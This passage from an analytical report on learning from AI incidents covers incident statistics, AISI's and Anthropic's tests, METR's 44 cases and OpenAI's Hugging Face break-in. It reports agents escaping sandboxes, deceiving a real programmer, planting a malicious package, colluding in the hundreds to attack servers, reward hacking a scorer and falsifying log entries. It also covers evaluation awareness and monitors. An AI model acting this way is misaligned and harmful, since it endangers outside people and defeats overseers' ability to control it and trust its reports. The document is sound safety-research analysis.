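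These totals are still useful as a minimum if the entries are accurate. Fifty well-supported cases of chatbots giving dangerous medical advice show that this has happened at least fifty times. The entries also help people find cases to study.

In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), the safety researcher Carl Macrae argued that hospitals had copied incident reporting from aviation but had put too much effort into collecting and counting reports and too little into investigating the problems behind them. A hospital with many reports may have more accidents or more conscientious staff, and managers who push for a lower number may get fewer reports without having fewer accidents. Laura de Vesine and Jamie Luck, who work on software reliability, similarly warned in a 2025 conference talk that raw incident counts produce spurious insights and perverse incentives. An AI laboratory that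 gave its testing team a target for the number of incidents would risk both.

### Why an average can miss a real improvement

Even if a company detected and recorded every incident, chance could still hide a change. Software companies often track their average time to fix an outage, known as MTTR (mean time to recovery, repair or resolve). In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Štěpán Davidovič of Google tested whether this average could reveal a real improvement. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.

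Davidovič used records of real incidents, including sets of 798, 350 and 2,186 from three companies. Davidovič split a company's incidents at random into two groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, as if the company had bought a product that sped up all its repairs, and compared the groups' average durations. Repeating this many times shows how often the improvement shows up in the averages. According to *Measuring Incident Duration*, a later analysis of the same problem, the groups contained roughly 50 to 300 incidents. That is about half of what each of the three companies recorded in 2019 (103, 173 and 609).

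The averages did not reliably show the improvement, and they could show one when nothing had changed. Medians did not work well either. When Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, the average repair time looked longer about a third of the time, even though every repair in one group had become faster. Only a company with thousands of incidents came close to a dependable answer, and Nash noted that nobody wants to have more incidents.

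The reason is that most repairs are short but a few are extremely long. *Measuring Incident Duration* uses a typical distribution in which half of all incidents end within 70 minutes but one in twenty lasts more than nine hours. The average is about two and a half hours, and the standard deviation is nearly twice that. With 100 incidents in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 26% of the average, while the improvement is only 10%. If the measured difference follows a normal curve, it will have the wrong sign about 35% of the time, which agrees with Nash's result.

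One remedy is to average the logarithms of the durations and convert the result back, which gives the geometric mean and makes the longest incidents count for less. *Measuring Incident Duration* tested how often this would detect an improvement at the usual level of statistical significance:

| True reduction in duration | Incidents in each group | Improvement detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
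| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years of data (8,000 incidents) to detect a 10% reduction, with 40 years before the change and 40 after. This is a more demanding standard than that of Davidovič, who found that the geometric mean began to work with about 500 incidents. The analysis also gives two reasons against Nash's advice to stop using such averages. Eighty companies could supply the same data in one year, and one company could detect a 50% reduction within two years.

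Both sides have a point, but AI laboratories are much closer to Nash's situation. Each has published a handful of serious incidents, so only a dramatic change would show in its averages. AISI's agents acted for up to three days before anyone noticed, and Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip. The average is about five weeks, which is far from both figures and could change a lot with the next case.

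Duration may also be the wrong thing to measure. Nash found no meaningful relationship between how long an incident lasted and how severe it was. One company's figures looked terrible because of a 116-hour incident that only involved updating some logs, and nobody there had been very worried about it.

Chance also distorts incident counts, as InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* notes in its summary of Davidovič's results. Suppose a laboratory expects 20 incidents a year and makes a change that lowers the expected number to 18. If incidents occur independently, there is still about a one-in-three chance that the count will be higher in the year after the change than in the year before.

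### Nine runs in 43 and one in 35

AISI's test avoids most of the problems with databases. AISI knew the exposure, which was 122 runs, examined every run, and published everything it found, so detection and reporting were probably close to complete. Readers can therefore ask whether Mythos 5 was really more likely to attack outsiders than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. The run is a better unit for comparing them than the action, because each run gave the model a new opportunity to behave well or badly. The action totals are misleading partly because the models had different numbers of runs. More importantly, actions within one run are not separate pieces of evidence. An agent that has invented a false identity is likely to do several more things with it, and an investigator could divide the same conduct into three actions or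 ten.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%).

With so few runs, the true rates could be quite different. A standard way to calculate the range, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share *p* and the number of runs *n*:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval is about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and about 0.5% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Intervals that overlap slightly, as these do, can still reflect a real difference, because it is unlikely that one model's true rate is near the top of its range while the other's is near the bottom. A direct comparison with Fisher's exact test shows that a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 50 if the models had the same true rate.

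All of this assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and included instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI's figures also suggest that some runs were linked. If nine Mythos 5 runs each contained at least one of the 17 actions, no run can have contained more than nine. But AISI says that the 19 actions came primarily from "a single sustained line of activity", so that activity probably extended over several runs.

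Suppose that three of the nine runs went wrong only because the agents found what an earlier agent had left behind. Without those leftovers, Mythos 5 would have had 6 bad runs in 43, with an interval of about 7% to 27%, and a split as uneven as 6 against 1 would occur about one time in eight even if the models were equally prone to bad runs. The number three is made up, but the example shows that a few such runs can turn a fairly convincing difference into a weak one. Testers can prevent this by giving every run its own copy of anything the agent can change, but they can't do this on the open internet.

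The misconfigured prompts would also explain part of the difference between the models if Mythos 5 received more of them than GPT-5.6 Sol did. AISI's public post doesn't break these runs down by model, and the count alone would leave a good deal of doubt. The best evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour comes from Anthropic's replays, which put different models in the same situation.

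Even a perfect comparison would describe only cyberattack exercises run with the filters off. Multiplying 21% by the number of people using Mythos 5 would give a frightening but meaningless number, because those people aren't using it under these conditions.

### What METR's 44 incidents add

A set of selected and examined cases falls between a single case and a database of everything. In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which drew on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and on information those companies had not made public. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Agents had escaped sandboxes, given themselves more access than they were supposed to have, made up results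 and tried to cover their tracks.

From AISI's incident alone, a reader couldn't tell whether the behaviour was peculiar to one model or to an unusually permissive test. A set like this, with cases from several developers and different kinds of work, makes both explanations much less likely. The Decoder slightly overstates the range when it says the incidents came from "all major AI companies", since only four contributed.

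The count of 44 incidents means very little by itself. It has no denominator, and it depends on what the companies had noticed and what they showed METR. If the next report contains 60 incidents, agents might have got worse, a fifth company might have joined, or the companies might have improved their monitoring. The Decoder also writes that the agents acted "deliberately", but investigators would need to support that conclusion for each of the 44 incidents.

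A curated set of incidents becomes more valuable when someone compares it with runs in which nothing went wrong. Medicine does this inexpensively with case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Vandenbroucke gives the example of ischaemic colitis, a bowel disease, in young adults. Researchers who collected scattered case reports noticed that the patients were mostly young women and suspected oral contraceptives. A case-control study then confirmed the suspicion.

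Investigators could do the same with agents. For each of the 44 incidents, they could pick two ordinary runs by the same model on a similar task, then check all 132 runs for a suspected factor, such as a task that was impossible to complete. Suppose the task was impossible in 30 of the 44 incident runs but in only 22 of the 88 ordinary ones. The odds of an impossible task would be 30 to 14 for the incident runs and 22 to 66 for the ordinary runs, so the odds ratio would be (30/14) / (22/66), or about 6.4. That would be good evidence of a connection, even if nobody knew the total number of incidents. It would not prove that impossible tasks cause incidents, because they may also differ from other tasks in some other way.

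Without ordinary runs for comparison, investigators can easily blame a factor that is equally common when all goes well. If 40 of 44 agents involved in incidents had internet access, that would look suspicious until someone found that nearly all agents have it.

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It also wanted those researchers to be able to search a model's training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred. This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of evidence, because investigators can use the detailed case to decide what to search for, then check whether it was rare.

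The weakness of investigating only the most serious cases is that severity often depends on luck. We may learn as much from a run in which a stranger happened to refuse the malicious code as from one in which the stranger accepted it. A laboratory that can do ten deep investigations a year would probably learn more by choosing seven for severity and three at random from the rest of the log.

### Which evidence answers which question

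| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can this happen at all? | One well-documented case | AISI's agent deceiving a real programmer |
| Is it true that this never happens? | One clear exception | AISI's assumption about models with alignment training |
| How did it happen? | One case in detail, with replays where possible | The *Helicobacter* experiment, Anthropic's replays |
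| What kinds of failure has nobody thought of? | Open-ended reports with free text | Banks' suspicious activity reports |
| Does it happen at more than one developer? | A varied set of examined cases | METR's 44 incidents |
| Which conditions make it more likely? | Incident runs compared with similar ordinary runs | The study of ischaemic colitis |
| How often does it happen? | Runs that went wrong, divided by all runs examined | 9 of 43 for Mythos 5, in AISI's test only |
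| Is one model worse than another? | Rates under the same conditions, with intervals and independent runs | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with reservations |
| Is it becoming more common? | Rates over time, with detection and reporting held steady or measured | Database totals cannot show this |
| Did a fix help? | A large change or a very large number of incidents | Davidovič's simulated 10% improvement |

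## Turning findings into lessons and checking that they hold

AI developers have too few serious incidents to tell from the counts whether a fix worked. They can check a fix in other ways, but only if they first write down the lesson precisely enough for someone to prove it wrong. Many published lessons aren't that precise. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published a post about what it had changed since its models attacked real companies during tests. Much of the post is specific, but near the end it says that the incidents had made better cybersecurity defences more urgent, and that the company was "redoubling our efforts in this direction". That is too vague for an engineer elsewhere to copy, or for anyone to show that Anthropic had failed to do it.

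### What a usable lesson contains

A usable lesson states the condition in which a problem arises, the mechanism by which it leads to harm, the change to make, the systems that need the change, and an observation that would show the lesson is wrong. The mechanism is easy to leave out, but without it readers can't tell whether a setup that looks different has the same weakness.

Anthropic's post contains most of what a better version of its sentence would need. The company wrote that its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents, which happened in an outside company's test environment. Its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by others, and it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A usable lesson might read like this:

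When an outside company tests an agent without its usual cyber safeguards, one wrong network setting can give the agent internet access. If staff only read transcripts afterwards, the agent can attack strangers' computers for hours. A monitor should therefore block the first unexpected internet connection, end the run and alert a person. This applies to every test in which an agent may attack computers, whoever runs it. Testers could check this lesson by secretly opening internet connections in some runs. The lesson is wrong if agents still do harm before the monitor stops them.

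Anthropic has built a monitor much like this one, and reported in September that it reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. That is encouraging, but the people who built the monitor already knew what those incidents looked like.

The August post also advises outside testers to state limits in prompts as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A model that has been told it has no access and then finds itself online may conclude that the internet it sees is fake. This advice is nearly a complete lesson and lacks only a check that it works. Anthropic's replays suggest that the check should cover behavior late in a run, because a reminder about scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns, and an instruction in the opening prompt may be a thousand actions old by the time it matters.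 Testers could run the same faulty exercise with both wordings and compare how often agents leave the permitted systems late in the run. If the rates are the same, they should repeat the instruction during the run instead of refining the opening prompt.

### How general a lesson should be

Mythos 5 published its malicious package under an unregistered name that appeared in the exercise. Having testers register every package name they mention would prevent an exact repeat but almost nothing else, since an agent that can't use one public service can try another. At the other extreme, the lesson "test agents more carefully" applies to every incident of the summer but is too vague to act on.

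A writer can find a lesson that is neither too specific nor too general by starting from the event and generalizing one detail at a time. For example, "a Python package" becomes "any public service", then "any system outside the exercise". At each step, the writer needs a reason to think that the mechanism behind the incident would still operate, and should stop when no identifiable person could make the change the lesson calls for.

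An experiment can sometimes justify extending a lesson beyond the incidents it came from. All of Anthropic's July incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises, so a cautious writer would have limited the lesson to such exercises. Anthropic then built simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and system administration that an agent could not complete without probing or breaking its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in about 60% of runs. This result justifies extending the lesson to other agents facing tasks they can't complete within their sandboxes, but not to ordinary work they can finish.

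The next step is to try a draft lesson on incidents that it didn't come from:

| Draft lesson | Anthropic's four test incidents | AISI's incident | Hugging Face break-in | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register package names used in exercises | Fits one | No | No | No |
| Check that the sandbox is sealed | Fits all four | No, internet access was deliberate | Only if the check had found the unknown flaw | No, the task used live websites |
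| Check beforehand that the task is solvable | Not January's, unclear for the others | Fits some runs | Fits | No |
| State limits as instructions | Fits all four | Fits | Unclear, prompt unpublished | Fits |

A lesson "fits" a case here if the fault it would fix was present. The fault's presence doesn't prove that the fix would have prevented the harm. AISI's case needed a different change from Anthropic's own, and Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

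The table also shows a weakness in Anthropic's lesson that testers should confirm, before a run, that the task can be solved. In the January incident this check would probably have passed, because the model broke its own target after it had started. The command for quitting then failed. "Make sure that an agent can always stop" would have been a better lesson for that case, and it would also help with tasks that become impossible for unforeseen reasons.

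Only the row about instructions might fit every case, and its effect may fade during a long run. Keeping several lessons at this middle level is probably better than looking for one that covers every case.

### Rebuilding the incident as a test

Rerunning the original transcripts showed what might have changed the models' behaviour at particular moments. Anthropic also rebuilt the situation to find out whether newer models would get into the same trouble from a fresh start. In the main scenario, a model has to capture a flag, but the only solution lies outside the stated scope, on a simulated internet. An AI model called the auditor creates this world, including the people in it, and tries to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking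 into someone else's system.

Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

Anthropic warns against reading much into the rates. They are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment because the auditor is trying to provoke harm. Nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear permissions, so the rates can't be converted into a risk for real users. In every run with severe harm, the model had also said something about its situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided the people were bots or actors.

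As in the replays, the models were right that something was fake, which makes their harmful actions harder to interpret. Anthropic didn't investigate these runs closely enough to separate justified suspicion from biased reasoning.

The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all faced the same kind of auditor and a gap between 82% and 33% is far too large to be chance. But Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which are older than Mythos 5, scored 21% and 22%. So the test suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually bad and that its successors are better, but not that the models have steadily improved. Anthropic also doubts that the test ranks its models precisely.

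Anthropic's summary of the replications slightly overstates the results. It says that Mythos 5 did worse across them than all of Anthropic's other production models. But in the sandbox scenarios, Anthropic's chart shows Sonnet 4.6 trying to escape in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models, including Mythos 5, attacked. The only model that did, in 38% of runs, was a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks.

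Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in the September sandbox scenarios, but later results show how much that 0% rate depended on the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on a different test, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of them. In its summary of testing on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated this as low severity.

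The newest model, Mythos 5.2, did better in the weakened sandbox, at 3.1% compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is the best evidence so far that Anthropic's changes are working, but Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, also suspected they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model.

Anthropic has tried to measure this suspicion by reading the models' internal activity. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge model connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The direction is unclear because suspicion can make a model behave better, or worse if it thinks nobody real can get hurt. Reporting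 the escape rate separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion would be a start, although the two groups might differ in other ways.

### The exercises that Anthropic left out

Anthropic also looked for a lesson about training. Some of its training exercises teach a model to accept failure. Developers take an ordinary task, make it impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and reward the model only if it gives up without trying to get around the obstacle.

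When Anthropic was training Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few such exercises. It wasn't sure they were any good, and weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy. It trained one version of the model with the exercises and another without them. The second version was also trained with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. It scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

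The company now thinks that the exercises weren't mainly responsible for the laziness and that leaving them out was a mistake. It bases this partly on an experiment. It trained another branch of Mythos 5 from a point midway through training, using a larger and more varied set of these exercises. A grader scored biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was about 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, which didn't get the extra exercises, and 2.8 for the branch that did.

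This is decent evidence that such exercises reduce biased reasoning. Both branches began as the same model, so their earlier training can't explain the result. But Anthropic compared only one branch of each kind, and the experiment used a broader set of exercises than the few it had originally left out. Anthropic also designed the 12 test scenarios to provoke biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other released models. The comparison seems to have used the same scenarios, which would tend to make Mythos 5 look worse than a branch that wasn't used to choose them.

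A bigger problem is that the score doesn't track harmful behaviour very well. Opus 4.6 had one of the worst scores for biased reasoning, clearly worse than Mythos 5's, yet it did severe harm in 21% of the capture-the-flag runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Different scenarios may explain part of this mismatch. Still, a lower score is weak evidence that the extra exercises would have kept Mythos 5 from publishing its package. Anthropic's claim that leaving them out "likely did contribute" is about as strong as the evidence allows.

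The decision itself may offer a better lesson than the exercises do. Anthropic's conclusion was that "we won't accept this sort of compromise as we train more powerful models". That is a promise about attitude, and the people who made the original decision probably didn't think they were compromising much, because their evaluations showed little difference. A usable version would deal with that:

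> When a safety exercise seems to make a model less useful, routine evaluations may be too noisy to show how much less safe the model would be without it. Before dropping the exercise, the developer should run enough tests to detect any loss of safety large enough to matter, including tests on long tasks with no permitted solution. The same applies to any training change made for usability. This lesson is wrong if such tests show no difference between the two original versions of Mythos 5.

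If Anthropic kept both versions, it could check this fairly cheaply by running them through the capture-the-flag scenario.

### Warnings before the Washington collision

A well-written lesson is no use if nobody acts on it. Aviation has some of the best evidence on this, because its investigators publish their recommendations and the replies. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents but can't order changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists among the probable causes the FAA's failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision near the airport.

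The helicopter was on a charted route beneath the approach to one of the runways. At the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter above the east bank of the river would have passed about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach. After a near collision in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving the route. CBS News' *NTSB finds a series of "systemic failures" led to D.C. midair crash* (2026) says that the FAA rejected the proposal. But the NTSB reported that it couldn't obtain any document containing the proposal or a reply, and that a member of the group remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security.

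The group later asked for three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the two aircraft eventually collided. The FAA didn't add them, because its charting rules used that term only for places on the ground. Nobody seems to have asked whether pilots needed the warning under another name.

Even a recommendation that the FAA had carried out caused trouble later. The helicopter chart exists because the NTSB recommended one after a jet and a helicopter nearly collided at the same airport in the 1980s. The FAA's rules required an annual review of the chart, but the agency couldn't document that these reviews had happened.

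Another case shows why it isn't enough for an organisation to say it has finished. In 2016 the NTSB asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers to teach controllers about two fatal collisions from the previous year. The companies did. The FAA replied that it had trained all its current controllers in "threat and error management", a general method for noticing risks, and later said it didn't intend to include the two accidents. The NTSB closed the recommendation in 2023 as "Unacceptable Action". When it interviewed the Washington airport's controllers after the 2025 collision, none knew the term "threat and error management" or the ideas behind it.

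Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told the Senate that the agency's recommendations had been "rejected, sidelined or just plain ignored", as quoted in FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year's DCA*. This involves some hindsight, because an account of one accident naturally includes the ignored warnings that pointed to it and leaves out those that no accident followed. Some of the advice was also expensive to follow. Homendy said that American Airlines had paid around $50,000 per plane to add one of the recommended traffic systems.

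But the case against the FAA doesn't depend only on hindsight. Between 2011 and 2024, a helicopter near the airport set off an airliner's collision-avoidance system at least once a month. After the crash, the FAA took only three days to remove that part of the route from its charts once the NTSB had issued an urgent recommendation on 11 March 2025.

### Reports that never arrive

The Washington investigation produced 50 new recommendations within a year, though CBS News counted 40. Many investigations don't get that far. Under international rules, a country should publish its final report on an accident within 12 months if possible, and otherwise publish an interim statement on each anniversary. *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* (Ryan, 2026) reports that investigators had completed only 140 of 268 investigations into commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023, according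 to a 2025 submission by the airline association IATA.

Other counts are somewhat higher. IATA gave 63% for 2019 to 2023 in a March 2026 report, and the Flight Safety Foundation found final reports for about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024. The datasets differ, so it isn't clear whether late reports had arrived in the meantime. The foundation's figure for fatal accidents was only 41%.

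The foundation's president, Hassan Shahidi, said the usual explanation is a shortage of expert staff, and that some cases are sensitive because investigators suspect someone crashed the plane on purpose. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) also quotes IATA's safety director as saying that without these reports "the industry can't learn". That is a slight overstatement, since the NTSB made its urgent recommendations about five weeks into its investigation, long before its final report. Investigators who understand one dangerous condition can publish that lesson before they finish the rest of the investigation.

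### A follow-up record for AI

AI has no public record like the NTSB's, in which each recommendation has a number, dated replies and a status such as "Open—Acceptable Response". One would be easy to start. For each recommendation, it should give the exact wording and date, who has to act, what they replied, what they changed, how to check whether the change works, and the result of that check. It should also include refusals and the reasons for them. Investigators could find no trace of the controllers' 2013 proposal. Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale when human reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, and the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have.

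Some entries for the incidents of 2026 might look like this:

| Change | Response so far | Check that would test it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a sandbox is sealed before every cyber test | Anthropic says outside tests resumed with this in place | Plant open connections without telling the testers | Open, acceptable response |
| End routine internet access in AISI's cyber tests | No longer standard, according to Anthropic | An outsider inspects the settings of a sample of tests | Open, acceptable response |
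| Train models to accept failure | Anthropic has expanded these exercises | Compare harmful actions across several pairs of training runs | Open, partly tested |
| Investigate the January incident in depth | Anthropic left this to METR in September | Published findings, or a dated statement of progress | Open, awaiting report |

All four stay open because even a good reply doesn't show that a change works. The FAA's training illustrates why the party that has to act shouldn't be the one to close an entry. METR could perhaps keep such a record for Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now work with Anthropic's internal tools and may publish assessments of incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

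Closed entries should also be reviewed, and a yearly review like the one the FAA required would be too slow for AI. AISI's outdated decision about internet access suggests that it would be better to repeat the checks with each major model release.

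## Judging a report written by someone with an interest in it

Most detailed reports on AI incidents come from the companies whose systems misbehaved, because those companies hold the transcripts and logs. A company's interest doesn't make its report wrong, and OpenAI's engineers know its network better than any outsider could. But readers should weigh the claims in a report differently depending on whether they help or hurt the company. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" (in the technical report, it wrote "could have"). That concession is easy to believe because it can only hurt the company. The same summary says that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim helps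 the company, and the outside investigators had no remit to test it.

### Six questions for the reader

A reader can answer most of these questions in a few minutes, usually from the first pages and the footnotes.

1. **Who wrote it?** A company describing its own failure has the best access and the strongest reason to choose its words carefully. Its admissions deserve more weight than its excuses.
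2. **Who paid?** Payment is only one kind of dependence. An unpaid investigator who needs the company's permission for the next investigation also has something to lose.
3. **Who set the questions and dates?** The answers inside the scope may be perfectly good, but the report's silence about anything outside it means nothing.
4. **Who could cut or change the text?** If the company could, damaging findings that survived are probably solid, since the company had its chance to object. The absence of a damaging finding is much weaker evidence.
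5. **What raw material is public?** The more a reader can check, the less the author's motives matter.
6. **What did the author later correct?** A dated correction is a reason to trust the author more and first accounts less. If there are no corrections, the report may be accurate, or nobody may have checked it.

For three of the main reports, the answers are roughly these:

| Question | OpenAI's technical report | Wijk and colleagues | Anthropic's September report |
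|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The company | Two METR staff, one Redwood researcher | The company |
| Payment | Its own | No fee, but free computing credits | Its own |
| Questions and dates | OpenAI | Seven agreed questions, dates set by OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Power to cut | OpenAI | OpenAI, for anything not public | Anthropic |
| Raw material | No agent messages or code, according to Forlini | Thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, others paraphrased | One full transcript |
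| Corrections | New findings linked from the July notice | Changes between drafts described in an appendix | Two, dated 10 September |

### Two accounts of the same attack

OpenAI's report and the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues came out on the same day, and they measure the attack differently. OpenAI's chapter on the intrusion mostly describes what the agents reached. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues counted how many agents took part. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

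These figures don't conflict, but they leave very different impressions. One skilled intruder could perhaps have reached 41 servers, whereas 700 agents joining in suggests the behaviour was widespread among agents that found the board. Someone repairing Hugging Face's servers needs the first set of figures, and someone deciding how far to trust the models needs the second.

The two reports do differ on motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and said they had tried to steal solutions from Hugging Face. The investigators thought the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's summary contains both explanations. It calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident, but later says that most agents already had the correct flag and that many kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer. Those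 beliefs were wrong, because the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have submitted the flags on the first day.

The first version is more comfortable for OpenAI. Looking up answers is a familiar kind of reward hacking (earning a good score by a route the designers didn't intend), and OpenAI says all current frontier language models do it. Hundreds of agents organising to deceive a scorer is harder to present as familiar. There is also an innocent explanation for the first version, since some agents did search for solutions, especially early on, and both motives could have been present. The investigators' version still deserves more weight, because they published more of their evidence and OpenAI conceded its central fact in the summary.

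The reports also seem to disagree about whether agents falsified records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all apparently small tests, in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record. But the investigators guessed that a model scoring the runs would have read transcripts like theirs. OpenAI could settle this by saying which logs it meant.

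According to both accounts, the tampering was aimed at the automated scorer and hardly ever at human reviewers, which counts in OpenAI's favour. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI's analysis drew on the investigators' work.

Hugging Face's own post-mortem isn't a fully independent check either, because OpenAI contributed to it. Victims can also have an interest in which lessons people draw from an incident. In OpenAI's first notice, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that AI safety would be solved "in the open". That may be right, but it also suits Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models.

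### The questions OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate, as Forlini reported, and on 29 July they agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
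6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, the one whose answer is most likely to help the company, because a badly designed test is easier to replace than a badly trained model. The question was still fair, since the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat.

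The investigation's scope did not include whether OpenAI's training had contributed to the incident, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI disclosed in its own report that during a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. These admissions are credible because they count against the company. But readers have only OpenAI's word for how large the effect was and whether it looked at the right training runs.

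OpenAI also set the dates to be covered. They run from 26 June, when OpenAI said a model first gained administrator access to the package server, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. These dates are sensible for a study of the attack, but not for finding out how OpenAI let it happen, because agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. They also leave out the days up to 19 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

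In practice, the investigators saw even less, with just one transcript from before 7 July, which they had requested. For the rest of that period, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

### Who could change the text

OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. It limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report had contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words came from an agent. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, and some figures on the agents' budgets.

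On the cover, Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This reassures readers that OpenAI didn't secretly remove something that would have changed their findings, but it doesn't cover facts that matter to other people's conclusions. For example, someone asking why the agents acted as they did in July might need a detail about training that was unimportant to an account of what they did.

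After reviewing an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) found that the company had marked its redactions accurately and that its stated reasons justified them on balance. In its 2026 statement, METR takes no position on whether OpenAI's redactions were justified.

OpenAI also influenced the text it didn't redact. It sent back comments, redactions or edits four times between 2 and 24 August, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Some of these changes were probably improvements, since OpenAI's staff could spot technical mistakes. But emphasis and tone largely determine how alarming a report sounds, and readers can't see the earlier drafts.

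The most useful disclosure is in a footnote, where Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They said this had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive claims.

The pressure this admission describes would make a report milder, so readers have little reason to discount the damaging findings, such as the 700 attackers. Praise for OpenAI's openness deserves more caution, as do gentle descriptions of things that could have been described harshly. The admission also makes the rest of the report more credible, because leaving it out would have been easy.

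### Whether the terms were good enough

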